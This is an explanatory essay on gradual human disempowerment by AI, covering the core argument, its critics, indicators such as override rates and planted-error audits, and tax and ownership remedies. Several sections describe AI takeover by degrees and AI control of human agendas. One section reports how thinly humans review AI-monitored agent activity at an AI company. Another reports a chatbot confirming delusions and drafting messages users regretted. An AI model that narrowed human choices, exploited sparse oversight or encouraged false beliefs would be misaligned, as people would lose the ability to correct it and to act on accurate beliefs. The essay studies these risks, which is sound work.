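# Proposals for slowing or averting gradual human disempowerment, and why none is yet known to work

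## The problem, and what a working plan would have to do

Gradual disempowerment is the possible step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace people in them. It could happen as firms and ministries hand work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. Each decision would make sense to whoever made it, but together the decisions would leave people with little say over how their societies run. No AI would have to deceive its makers and seize power, as in the better-known accounts of AI catastrophe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Position*, a paper first released in January 2025 and published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They argue that the loss could become effectively irreversible, and that it would then be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that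 ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

### The argument in six steps

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by an organisation that advises people on choosing a career, breaks the argument into six claims:

1. Large societal systems, meaning structures such as economies and states that people shape and that shape their lives, serve human interests tolerably well.
2. Several things keep them that way, among them votes, consumer spending, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
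3. A system that relies less on people, and more on capable AI, will serve people less well.
4. AI may well win key roles from people, partly because it pursues the directions it receives more ruthlessly, and this can pull the system still further from human interests.
5. Once one system drifts, the others become more likely to drift as well. Powerful economic actors, for instance, have long had influence over governments.
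6. People could therefore lose influence over all of these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The first claim is weaker than it may sound, since 80,000 Hours grants that economies and states also produce wars and pollution, and bases the claim on the long rise in population, wealth and life expectancy. The argument depends much more on the third claim, that societies have treated people decently partly because they could not run without them.

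To make that idea precise, Kulveit and colleagues separate explicit from implicit influence. Explicit influence is the deliberate steering of a system. In a city bus service, for example, passengers can complain to the council, vote out councillors who cut a route, or stop buying tickets, and drivers can strike. Implicit influence is the effect people have on a system because it needs their work, taxes, obedience or attention. The bus service needs drivers, so it pays a wage they can live on and sets shifts they can bear, often without anyone having to demand it. If the buses drove themselves, the council would still hold elections and take complaints, but the drivers would lose their implicit influence. They would still have the right to strike, but a strike would no longer stop any buses. Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence in this way, so a society can lose much of its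 explicit influence without changing any laws.

### How the loss would feed on itself

Competition drives disempowerment in the economy. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates this with a hammer factory whose owner has known the workers' families for years and does not want to lay anyone off. A competitor buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and at lower cost. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must automate or close. If this happens in every trade, the labour share (the part of national income that pays for human work) falls. People then have less to spend, producers have less reason to cater to them, and investors follow the remaining money into further automation. Managers can lose control too. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI, after which the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy.

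A state needs people to pay taxes, to fight and to enforce its laws, which gives its rulers a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the state's revenue, or if automated systems replaced its police and soldiers. Kulveit told CBS News that states which do not need their citizens are "less likely to be democratic", and he pointed to today's oil states as the nearest comparison. If a government that depends less on its people also listens to them less, they can oppose further automation less effectively, and that automation reduces the government's dependence on them again. Its officials may also no longer understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change them.

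Culture changes as people produce news, songs, ideologies and habits and copy the ones they like. If AI produces most of this material, media companies can tune it to hold attention. This shifts the audience's preferences, which in turn change politics and determine which content pays next. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of mostly critical notes on the paper, calls it a great point that cultural change has so far had to keep people alive and economically productive, and that this constraint disappears once the economy runs without human work. Beliefs that harm the people who hold them can then spread without making their society poorer or weaker.

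Kulveit and colleagues stress that the three loops also drive one another. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts change how people vote and what they buy. People who lose influence in one area ordinarily use their influence in another to compensate. Workers who lost bargaining power in past economies, for example, could still vote or appeal to the press. If people's influence declined in all three areas at once, they would not have this remedy.

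People's share of influence could shrink in this way while they stay well off, which is called relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. Relative disempowerment may be hard to recognise as a problem, and 80,000 Hours allows that some versions would look like a utopia, with benevolent AI managing a happy society. But people's comfort would last only as long as whoever or whatever holds the influence continues to provide it, and they would have few means of their own to prevent absolute disempowerment.

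*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or cripple civilisation, calls disempowerment permanent only where people have lost their influence and have also lost, for good, any realistic means of restoring it. People often hand decisions to others while keeping the ability to change the rules or withdraw the authority. On this definition, a society could delegate a great deal to AI and remain in charge, provided it could still take the work back.

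### Why obedient AI would not settle the matter

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which in its narrow sense means that an AI system does what its user or developer intends. If every AI obeys some person, one might expect people as a whole to stay in control.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that making AI obedient would not necessarily prevent disempowerment. The robots in the hammer factory obey their owner perfectly, but competition forces the owner to use them to replace the workforce. The most capable systems will also mostly work for companies and state bodies, pursuing growth, profit or security on their behalf. Those goals fitted human interests partly because the organisations needed people. An AI that follows instructions to meet a sales target, and does so more skilfully than any manager, will widen any existing gap between the target and what is good for customers. The blogger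 thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, goes further and treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI to a given user.

An obedient AI could also warn its owner, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops this into a serious objection. Only dozens of people control the leading AI companies and the dominant states. If alignment were solved, they would have truthful and highly capable AI advisers to tell them that they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. The notes add that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Their author guesses that the disempowerment of everybody despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The estimate is rough, based on a couple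 of days' work, and the author also reports trying to build the best case for the paper and finding it more convincing than expected.

The objection is strong against the claim that all humans would lose influence, but much weaker against the claim that most would. According to the same notes, the mechanism is far more persuasive as an account of how markets and cultural change could strip influence from the majority while a few owners keep theirs, without anyone plotting to seize power. The former bus driver would be about as badly off in either case, so a plan that protects only the owners would be inadequate.

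Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario from sociology, observing that it uses only feedback that makes matters worse. The scenario leaves out the movements, conflicts and changes of mind through which societies have redirected technologies before, and so depicts a society that slides towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, possibly set off by the mere anticipation of very advanced systems. This seems right about how people behave, and it means that a plan need not create resistance from nothing. He offers his historical parallels as illustrations, without claiming that AI will repeat them. But the people who resisted in the past were still doing work that states and companies needed, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that resistance would succeed against a state or company that can do without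 them.

People still disagree about how large the risk is. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and gives four reasons to think the problem might not be pressing. Advanced AI might solve it by default. Disempowerment without scheming AI might be harmful without being an existential catastrophe. There might be no good solutions. And a future that AI controls might be as good as the alternatives, or nearly as good. The organisation still considers the problem potentially very important, and mainly recommends more research.

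### Four families of response

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. People inside the industry have not supplied one since. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that an OpenAI employee published in a personal capacity in 2026, rejects outright the idea that humans should surrender their primacy, but concedes that it is difficult to describe how they would stay in control alongside vastly more capable machines.

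Kulveit and colleagues suggest four broad directions. The first is to develop metrics for human and AI influence in the economy, culture and politics, and to define warning signs in advance. The second is to limit AI's influence through rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, and cultural norms that favour human agency. The third is to strengthen human influence through sturdier democratic processes, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that act for human interests and can keep pace with their competitors. The fourth is ecosystem alignment, which is research on keeping a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems responsive to human interests.

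These proposals differ in kind. Measurement changes nothing until somebody acts on the result, and ecosystem alignment is so far only a research programme. The limits and the strengthening measures are closer to policies, which might either slow the loss of human influence or avert it, leaving people with influence that lasts. For example, a rule that keeps human drivers on buses for ten more years slows the loss. That delay could be worth a great deal if people develop something better in that time, but little if they do not.

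### Five conditions for a plan

If the six steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument describe the danger correctly, a plan has to meet five conditions to avert it.

A working plan has to address the cause of disempowerment, which on this account is that societal systems stop depending on people. A generous settlement for bus drivers dismissed because of automation would restore their incomes but not their influence. A plan could preserve some real need for people, or it could build explicit influence that would survive the loss of that need. The second option is harder than it looks, because much of today's explicit influence would fail along with the implicit influence that comes from being needed.

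A working plan has to survive competition. The owner of the hammer factory wanted to keep the workers but could not afford to. Armies face the same pressure, because waiting for human decisions makes them slower than an enemy that doesn't wait. Kulveit told CBS News that people who merely compete with the machines "will probably lose". A measure therefore has to put its adopters at very little disadvantage, bind their rivals too, or bring a benefit that makes up for the disadvantage. If only the most conscientious firm or country held back, the main effect would be to shift business and power to the others.

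A working plan would also have to remain enforceable after people have lost their bargaining power. Laws hold because somebody can punish those who break them, and at present that power ultimately rests with a population that can strike, withhold taxes, refuse orders or vote a government out with some confidence that it will go. An electorate may well pass a strong law while it still has this leverage, but the law has to bind companies and officials later, when they need the electorate much less and would gain from repealing it or quietly ignoring it. Proposals should therefore be judged by whether they would hold at that later point, though many look best when they are adopted.

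A plan must also avoid burden shifting, where people protect their influence in one system by relying more heavily on another, which then becomes the weak point. Kulveit and colleagues' fifth step, the spread of drift from one system to the next, makes this a constant hazard.

Finally, a plan has to reveal failure early enough for people to correct it. In the scenario, people's ability to respond declines over time, while the early stages feel like success. The first firms to adopt AI prosper, the first politicians to rely on AI advisers win elections, and signs of drift appear only later. Skills decay in the meantime. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising what AI agents do for them lose the ability to do it, so nobody can step in when something goes wrong. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow danger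 permits a slow response, because people will understand the problem better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. That is reassuring only if they keep the ability to respond. A plan therefore needs indicators that change while people can still take the work back, and a threshold, fixed in advance, at which somebody with the power to act must do so.

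## Measuring how much influence people keep

Nobody can tell whether a remedy for gradual disempowerment works without measuring the influence people still have. A government that taxes AI income has to know how much of it there is, and a regulator that reserves certain decisions for people has to know who really makes them. Measurement is also the only way to tell slowing from averting. Suppose a law keeps human drivers on the buses, but over the next ten years the council changes fewer and fewer routes in response to complaints. The law has saved jobs, but passengers have lost influence, and measurement needs to reveal that loss well before the tenth year.

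Influence is hard to observe. If a council changes no transit routes for a year, it may be ignoring complaints, or its passengers may be content. Researchers therefore look for things they can count that should change when influence changes.

### Indicators for the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each of the three systems. For the economy, they propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the share that goes to capital. National accounts today divide income mainly between workers and owners of capital, so they count what the hammer factory's robots and AI agents earn together with the return on its building. A separate figure would show how much production had come to rely on AI, but not who owns or directs the AI. It could be the same in a country where every household owned an equal stake as in one where ten people owned everything. It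 could also understate the change. If AI does a bookkeeper's work for a hundredth of the price, the bookkeeper's job disappears but the AI adds very little to GDP.

The share of major decisions that AI makes is a more direct measure of influence, but it requires determining who made each decision. A board that always approves its AI's plans has formally made every decision itself. "Major" is also hard to define, since ten thousand small loan refusals can affect a town more than a single merger does.

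For culture, the proposed indicator is the share of widely consumed content that AI produces. This measures who makes the content but not who chooses what people see or hear. If people write every song but an AI system picks which ones listeners hear, the indicator is zero. It also counts a weather report the same as a political video that changes how its viewers vote.

To measure people's influence over the state, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, reasoning that people can hardly contest laws they cannot follow. But tax codes were long and obscure before AI, and lobbying or trade agreements can lengthen them further without it. A short, clear statute that gave all discretion to an automated agency would count as simple but leave citizens with less say than before. AI might also explain long statutes to the people they affect, in which case laws could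 become more complex without people losing much influence.

These indicators are still worth collecting, because a sharp rise in several at once would be hard to explain away. But they mostly measure what AI does, and a society also needs to know what people could still change if they wanted to.

### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, note that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. They model this erosion using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions.

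When a committee of five councillors chooses a site for a bus depot by majority vote, any three who agree can decide the outcome. In the model, each group of three is a decisive coalition, and it is minimal because it can no longer decide the outcome if one member leaves. The committee has ten such groups. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

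They then describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

- **Human disenfranchisement.** People leave the decision. The council hands most of the work to software and cuts the committee to three members, any two of whom can now decide.
- **AI enfranchisement.** AI systems become deciders. If they take two of the five seats, the committee still has ten minimal coalitions of three, so two of the metrics look perfectly healthy. The change appears only in the membership. Just one of the ten trios now consists entirely of councillors, and in three of them a single councillor joins both AI systems to outvote the other two people.
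- **AI agenda control.** AI chooses the options. All five councillors keep their seats, but an AI system has already cut forty possible sites to three. The vote itself is as human as ever, although the AI alone disposed of the other thirty-seven sites.

In a 2026 RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of these because people do not know about options they never see. Measuring it in the depot case would require examining the choice among all forty sites, which would be possible only if the council had kept a record of the ones the AI discarded.

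The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux offer it as a reference point for measuring how far erosion has gone. However, a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and nobody would call that disempowerment. A handful of human owners who decided everything would meet the definition too, with no AI among them. The end state is therefore informative only if we also know who belongs to the coalition.

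Much of an economy lacks the members and voting rules that a committee has. The price of hammers, for example, isn't set by a vote, and two analysts could reasonably give quite different accounts of who belongs to the decisive coalition for it. Moon and Boudreaux maintain that the metrics apply to a wide variety of decision processes. Boudreaux says that RAND is now developing "agency audits", which governments, companies or researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, so the claim has yet to be tested in practice.

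In the meantime he suggests watching simpler trends: how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI has authority over. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux expects this to become harder as people lose the necessary expertise and as AI becomes difficult to remove from the structures that rely on it. A bus operator could run such a test by putting human drivers and dispatchers in charge of the network for one weekend a year and recording which routes failed.

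### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the easiest of these warning signs to collect, and perhaps also to misread. Suppose an AI system recommends whether to grant welfare claims, and officials review 10,000 recommendations a year. They overturn 700 in the first year, but only 150 two years later. The drop could mean that the AI now makes fewer mistakes, or that officials have stopped checking its recommendations carefully. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about dependence on AI at work, argues more generally that being "in the loop" may not amount to meaningful control if people become less able to challenge what the AI produces.

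The office can separate the two explanations by planting errors. Each year it adds 100 deliberately wrong recommendations to the officials' ordinary work, counts how many they catch, and withdraws the rest before they affect any claimant. Officials might catch 70 in the first year and 30 two years later. If they rarely overturn correct recommendations, and the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, the office can estimate how many errors the AI made each year by dividing the number of overrides by the share of planted errors caught.

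| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Overrides per 10,000 real cases | 700 | 150 |
| Estimated AI errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| Estimated errors that get through | 300 | 350 |

In this example both explanations are true. The AI makes half as many mistakes as before, but slightly more wrong decisions reach claimants because officials catch a smaller share of the mistakes. If the officials had stayed as alert as in the first year, 150 overrides would have implied about 214 errors, of which only 64 would have got through. The override rate is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

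A test with 100 planted errors can detect a fall from 70 errors spotted to 30, but not a fall from 70 to 62, because chance alone would seldom move the count by more than about 13 between two such tests. The test would overstate the officials' vigilance if they learned when it was under way or if the planted errors were cruder than the AI's own. An official may also spot an error but lack the authority or time to correct it, so the office would have to count corrections as well as errors spotted. The office could also test agenda control, which an override rate does not measure at all, by deleting a good option from the AI's shortlist and seeing whether anybody asked for it.

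### Disempowerment in individual conversations

People also hand judgements to AI in private, where no office counts them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

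The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly rated the potential for these outcomes. One AI model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a user who occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a moral question would count as mild, and one who trusts only Claude's ethical guidance would count as severe. The researchers worked from automated summaries and did not read users' conversations without permission.

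Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

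Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs about reality, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Typically, they sent a message that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred. The researchers think these rates are probably lower bounds, because few people return to a chatbot to report regrets.

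The numbers are less precise than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and one level is the difference between mild and moderate. Because the outcomes are so rare, a few false alarms per thousand conversations could distort the totals. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as high-precision estimates.

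The trend over time is even harder to interpret. Ordinary conversations are deleted after a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that year, even within the riskiest topics, and rose sharply around June 2025. People may have been deferring to Claude more, but it could also be that different people were leaving ratings or that users had grown more comfortable confiding in it. Better models alone may have produced part of the rise, because as users find fewer plain mistakes to complain about, other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of those they rate.

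Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This was true even when they had apparently come to believe something false, though not when they had acted in ways they regretted. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect disempowerment, and a company that trained its models on raw approval might make the problem worse. To test whether training already did this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. They then had a standard preference model, the kind of system that scores answers during training, pick the best of up to 32 responses to each prompt. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average response, so it offered no real protection.

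All this concerns individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns people's influence over whole societies. Someone can be well informed and act on their own values, yet have no influence over the local bus service. Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual and societal disempowerment are connected through the workplace. People who work with AI will probably compete with those who work alone before fully autonomous AI competes with either. If those working with AI win because they are more efficient, but mostly defer to it, economically important work will drift away from what people value, even though a person has signed off on all of it.

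Their definition also leaves out some losses of skill that matter for societies. It counts losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to understand the world or act on their values. They give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS, whom they would not count as disempowered. This is sensible for an individual, but a society in which nobody could run the buses without AI would have lost its means of taking the work back. Unlike conversation logs, the weekend test would reveal that loss.

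### How much of its own work one AI company delegates

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also introduces a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how far the company relies on AI to build AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work (AL3 or above), and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

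A rise that steep in six months is unlikely to be pure noise, and it shows how fast an organisation can change its habits once the tools are good enough. The exact figure is less reliable. Anthropic compiled it from its own internal records, including Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The scale also has sharp thresholds, so if staff begin to give slightly less detailed instructions, many tasks can cross from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time.

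More fundamentally, the index measures who does the work rather than how much influence people have over it. A researcher who used to write code and now directs a dozen AI agents may have gained influence over the result, or may be approving plans too long to read. The index would rise in either case. Boudreaux says his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build software he never could have built alone.

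Anthropic's oversight figures bear more directly on control, but they are ambiguous in the same way as the welfare office case. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and an online monitor checked every action before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. This could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was lenient, and planting known bad actions would help to show which. A second system examines activity afterwards and, Mint reports, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in every thousand. Together, these figures imply that a person sees roughly one transcript in every one or two million through this system. Human oversight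 at Anthropic therefore depends heavily on AI systems to decide what people see, which is very close to what Moon and Boudreaux mean by agenda control.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has taken the only close outside look at the pace of this work. It interviewed Anthropic's staff, examined internal data, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This finding is about speed, so it does not confirm the 26%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions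 make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to speed up. His reason is fair, and it could apply to almost any detailed measurement of AI development.

Job statistics cover far more of society and have the opposite weakness. Anyone can inspect them, but they seldom isolate the effect of AI. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic estimates how much of each occupation Claude can perform, taking into account how often it succeeds and how much each task matters to the job. The estimates are high for data entry keyers and database architects, among others. If employers began hiring fewer young people in such occupations, AI would be an obvious possible cause, but many of these jobs are also easy to do remotely, so firms might instead have moved them abroad or decided that beginners are too hard to train from a distance. Even a fall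 in hiring that was clearly due to AI would show only a loss of implicit influence, and would be little evidence of whether voters could still get a law changed.

### Baselines, tipping points and the duty to act

Measuring lost influence requires a starting point, and nobody has a good one. Kulveit and colleagues observe that societies lack outside reference points for judging how well their large systems serve people. AI's share of decisions started at zero, but people's influence was already less than complete before AI. No one recorded, for example, how much influence passengers had over bus routes in 1990. Even recent records are disappearing, as Sharma and colleagues found when they had to use rated conversations in place of ordinary ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's effects is struggling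 to keep up with the technology. The longer measurement is delayed, the less useful a baseline will be, because it will describe a society that has already changed.

No one knows where the point of no return lies, either. A society might lose the skills or political standing to reverse course long before it reached Moon and Boudreaux's end state. Kulveit and colleagues leave thresholds and tipping points as open research questions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure, with the levels depending on what each area requires. Until someone can locate the tipping points, any such minimum will be partly a guess, which is a reason to set it cautiously and to test regularly whether people can still take over.

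The last obstacle is political. The welfare office could announce in advance that if officials caught fewer than half of the planted errors, it would cut their caseloads and suspend the AI's recommendations until they improved. That rule would make the measurement a safeguard, provided that someone outside the office could enforce it. METR has no such power over Anthropic, which invited METR in and kept the right to redact its report. Anthropic also chose which figures to publish about itself, and could stop publishing them. The organisations best placed to measure the loss of human influence are often the ones that gain from delegating more to AI, and none of them is currently required to delegate less if the results are bad.

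## Taxing AI income and sharing ownership

If AI takes over much of the work people are now paid to do, governments could tax the income from AI and distribute the money to the public, or they could give everyone a share in its ownership. Both remedies can interrupt the economic loop by restoring some of the spending power that households lose with their wages. Whether they also give people lasting influence depends on who holds the assets behind the payments and who can stop the payments.

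### How a falling labour share reaches the household

Kulveit and colleagues note that pay has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century and that consumer spending makes up around 70%. The two figures are connected because most people get their spending money mainly from work.

Suppose the hammer factory has 60 workers, each paid $50,000 a year, and replaces 40 of them with AI services that cost $500,000 a year. Those workers lose $2 million a year in wages. A quarter of that goes to the AI company, and the rest becomes profit for the owner or lower prices for customers. The former workers save a few dollars a year on hammers but cut their other spending, so the town's shops sell less. The owner and the AI company's shareholders spend some of their gains, but they buy different things and invest more of the money. If this happens across the economy, producers shift toward customers with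 more to spend and make less for people who live on wages.

Workers' total pay can rise even if labour's share of income falls. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the US economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, by 2030 AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and GDP growth rises to 15% a year. With that drop in labour share, total pay would fall only if output grew by less than a third. Three years of 15% growth would raise output by about 52%, so total pay would rise. But nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed, and higher pay for other workers would not support them. The scenarios are illustrations, and in the mildest one AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point.

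Few households could live on income other than wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022 and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, typically their own homes. A cheap house in Kansas City isn't used to make computers, robots or energy, so automation would add little to its value.

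The damage could also pass to people who have not yet started work. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, modelled an economy in which code written by skilled workers one year still runs the next, reducing the need for new code and for people to write it. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* explains that this matters for saving because young people mostly own their labour and save part of their wages, while older people own most of the financial wealth and spend it.

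In a simplified example, young workers earn 100 and save 30, while retired owners receive 40 in profits and spend it all. Smart machines then cut wages to 70 and raise profits to 80. Total income rises from 140 to 150, but the young now save only 21. The next generation starts with 30% less capital, so it produces and earns less, and the decline can continue. Benzell and colleagues conclude that, under certain conditions, everyone is worse off in the long run because people cannot afford what the machines produce. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff criticises single-agent models because, unlike this life-cycle model, they ignore how one generation can gain by impoverishing the next.

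The result depends heavily on who saves. Trammell and Patel expect wealthy owners to save more of their income than everyone else, in which case capital would keep growing but fewer and fewer people would own it. In Benzell and colleagues' model, the country instead runs short of capital. Young people without wealth do badly in both cases, but a government would need to know which one it faced. Benzell and colleagues find that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the decline, but that blunt policies, such as weakening intellectual property or restricting the supply of labour, can make it worse.

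### Who pays and who can stop the payments

Several remedies would give a household the same income this year while leaving it in very different positions later.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who holds the asset | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI services, compute or capital | Buyers of AI services, or owners of AI and hardware | Private owners | The legislature |
| Universal cash payment | Taxpayers | Private owners | The legislature, often in a single budget |
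| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | The state | The government, within any constitutional limits |
| Windfall clause, a company's promise to share exceptional profits | The company's shareholders | The company | The company, unless a contract binds it |
| Shares for individuals | Taxpayers or existing shareholders | Each person | The state, by taxing or seizing them; the holder can also sell |
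| Compute for individuals | The state or AI companies | Usually whoever runs the data centre | Whoever runs the data centre, or the state |

### Taxing wages, spending and machines

Governments now raise much of their money by taxing wages, so automation would reduce their revenue just as more people needed help. In Korinek and Lockwood's model (*Public finance in the age of AI*, 2026), the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of GDP, is *s* / (1 + *εs*), where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. US taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of GDP. The table shows what would happen if wage taxes had to raise all of that, with *ε* set at 0.5 for illustration.

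| Labour share | Wage tax rate needed to raise 25% of GDP | Most that any wage tax could raise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 46% of GDP |
| 45% | 56% | 37% of GDP |
| 25% | 100% | 22% of GDP |
| 10% | Impossible | 9.5% of GDP |

Wage taxes could therefore remain workable even in the extreme scenario for 2030, although the rates would be painfully high. They stop being workable later, when labour's share of income has shrunk to a quarter or less.

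Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing spending during a period in which people do little paid work but still do most of the consuming. A tax on the ordinary return to capital penalises people who save now and spend later, whereas a constant tax on spending takes the same proportion whenever they spend, so it doesn't discourage saving. It also applies wherever the money came from. With a 25% tax, someone needs $125 to buy $100 worth of goods, and effectively loses 20% of their purchasing power, whether they are spending wages or existing wealth. In the model, a government can always replace a tax on ordinary capital returns with a higher spending tax and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes, among other things, that nobody faces limits on borrowing and that people's earning power stays constant.

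A spending tax leaves poor households worse off unless the government returns the money. If 99 households spend $20,000 a year each and one spends $2,020,000, a 25% tax raises $1 million, enough to pay each household $10,000. Each of the 99 pays $5,000 in tax and ends up $5,000 ahead, while the rich household pays $505,000.

This would help people's incomes considerably but do much less to preserve their influence. If the rich household reinvests most of its income in AI companies, it pays no tax on that money until it spends it, while directing more and more of the economy. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a flat spending tax with equal payments is efficient in a fully automated economy, but point out that it still allows ownership to become completely concentrated. Because they also care about who controls the means of production, they want a steeply progressive tax on capital, even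 though they expect it to slow growth. Korinek and Lockwood accept a capital tax in this period mainly as a fallback, for when tax evasion or administrative costs limit how much a spending tax can raise.

#### Tokens, compute and robots

Many proposals would tax AI more directly. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish taxes on things people consume from taxes on equipment that produces other things. A tax on tokens, the units of text that a language model generates, works like a sales tax if it applies when a person buys an AI service for private use. Governments could collect it through existing value-added taxes, exempting businesses. A tax on owning chips or robots falls on investment, so it discourages firms from building equipment that would make goods cheaper. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep such taxes for later.

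Others want to discourage that investment now. Business Standard's *An AI-driven efficient economy could also end up eliminating all demand* describes *The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. The paper considers basic income, capital income taxes, shared ownership and retraining, and concludes that only a levy on firms for each worker they replace with a machine would stop them from automating away their own customers. Suppose a firm saves $40,000 by replacing a worker, whose lost wages cut sales at 100 firms by $50,000 in total. The firm's own sales fall by only about $500, so it automates, and so do the other 99. A cash payment to the worker would restore some of the lost sales, but the firm would still save $40,000 by automating. A levy would reduce that saving.

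Whether an automation tax is worthwhile depends on how much human work is still worth protecting. Korinek and Lockwood report earlier research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, which found that taxing labour-replacing technology can steer inventors towards tools that make workers more productive, but that this no longer works once labour has lost most of its economic value. The tax can therefore slow disempowerment during the transition, but its revenue would have to pay for something more durable.

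#### Harvesting an economy that AI owns

Korinek and Lockwood also model a later period in which an AI entity owns all the capital and spends part of its output on its own aims. People receive only what the state collects from the AI entity. The state must then choose how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year.

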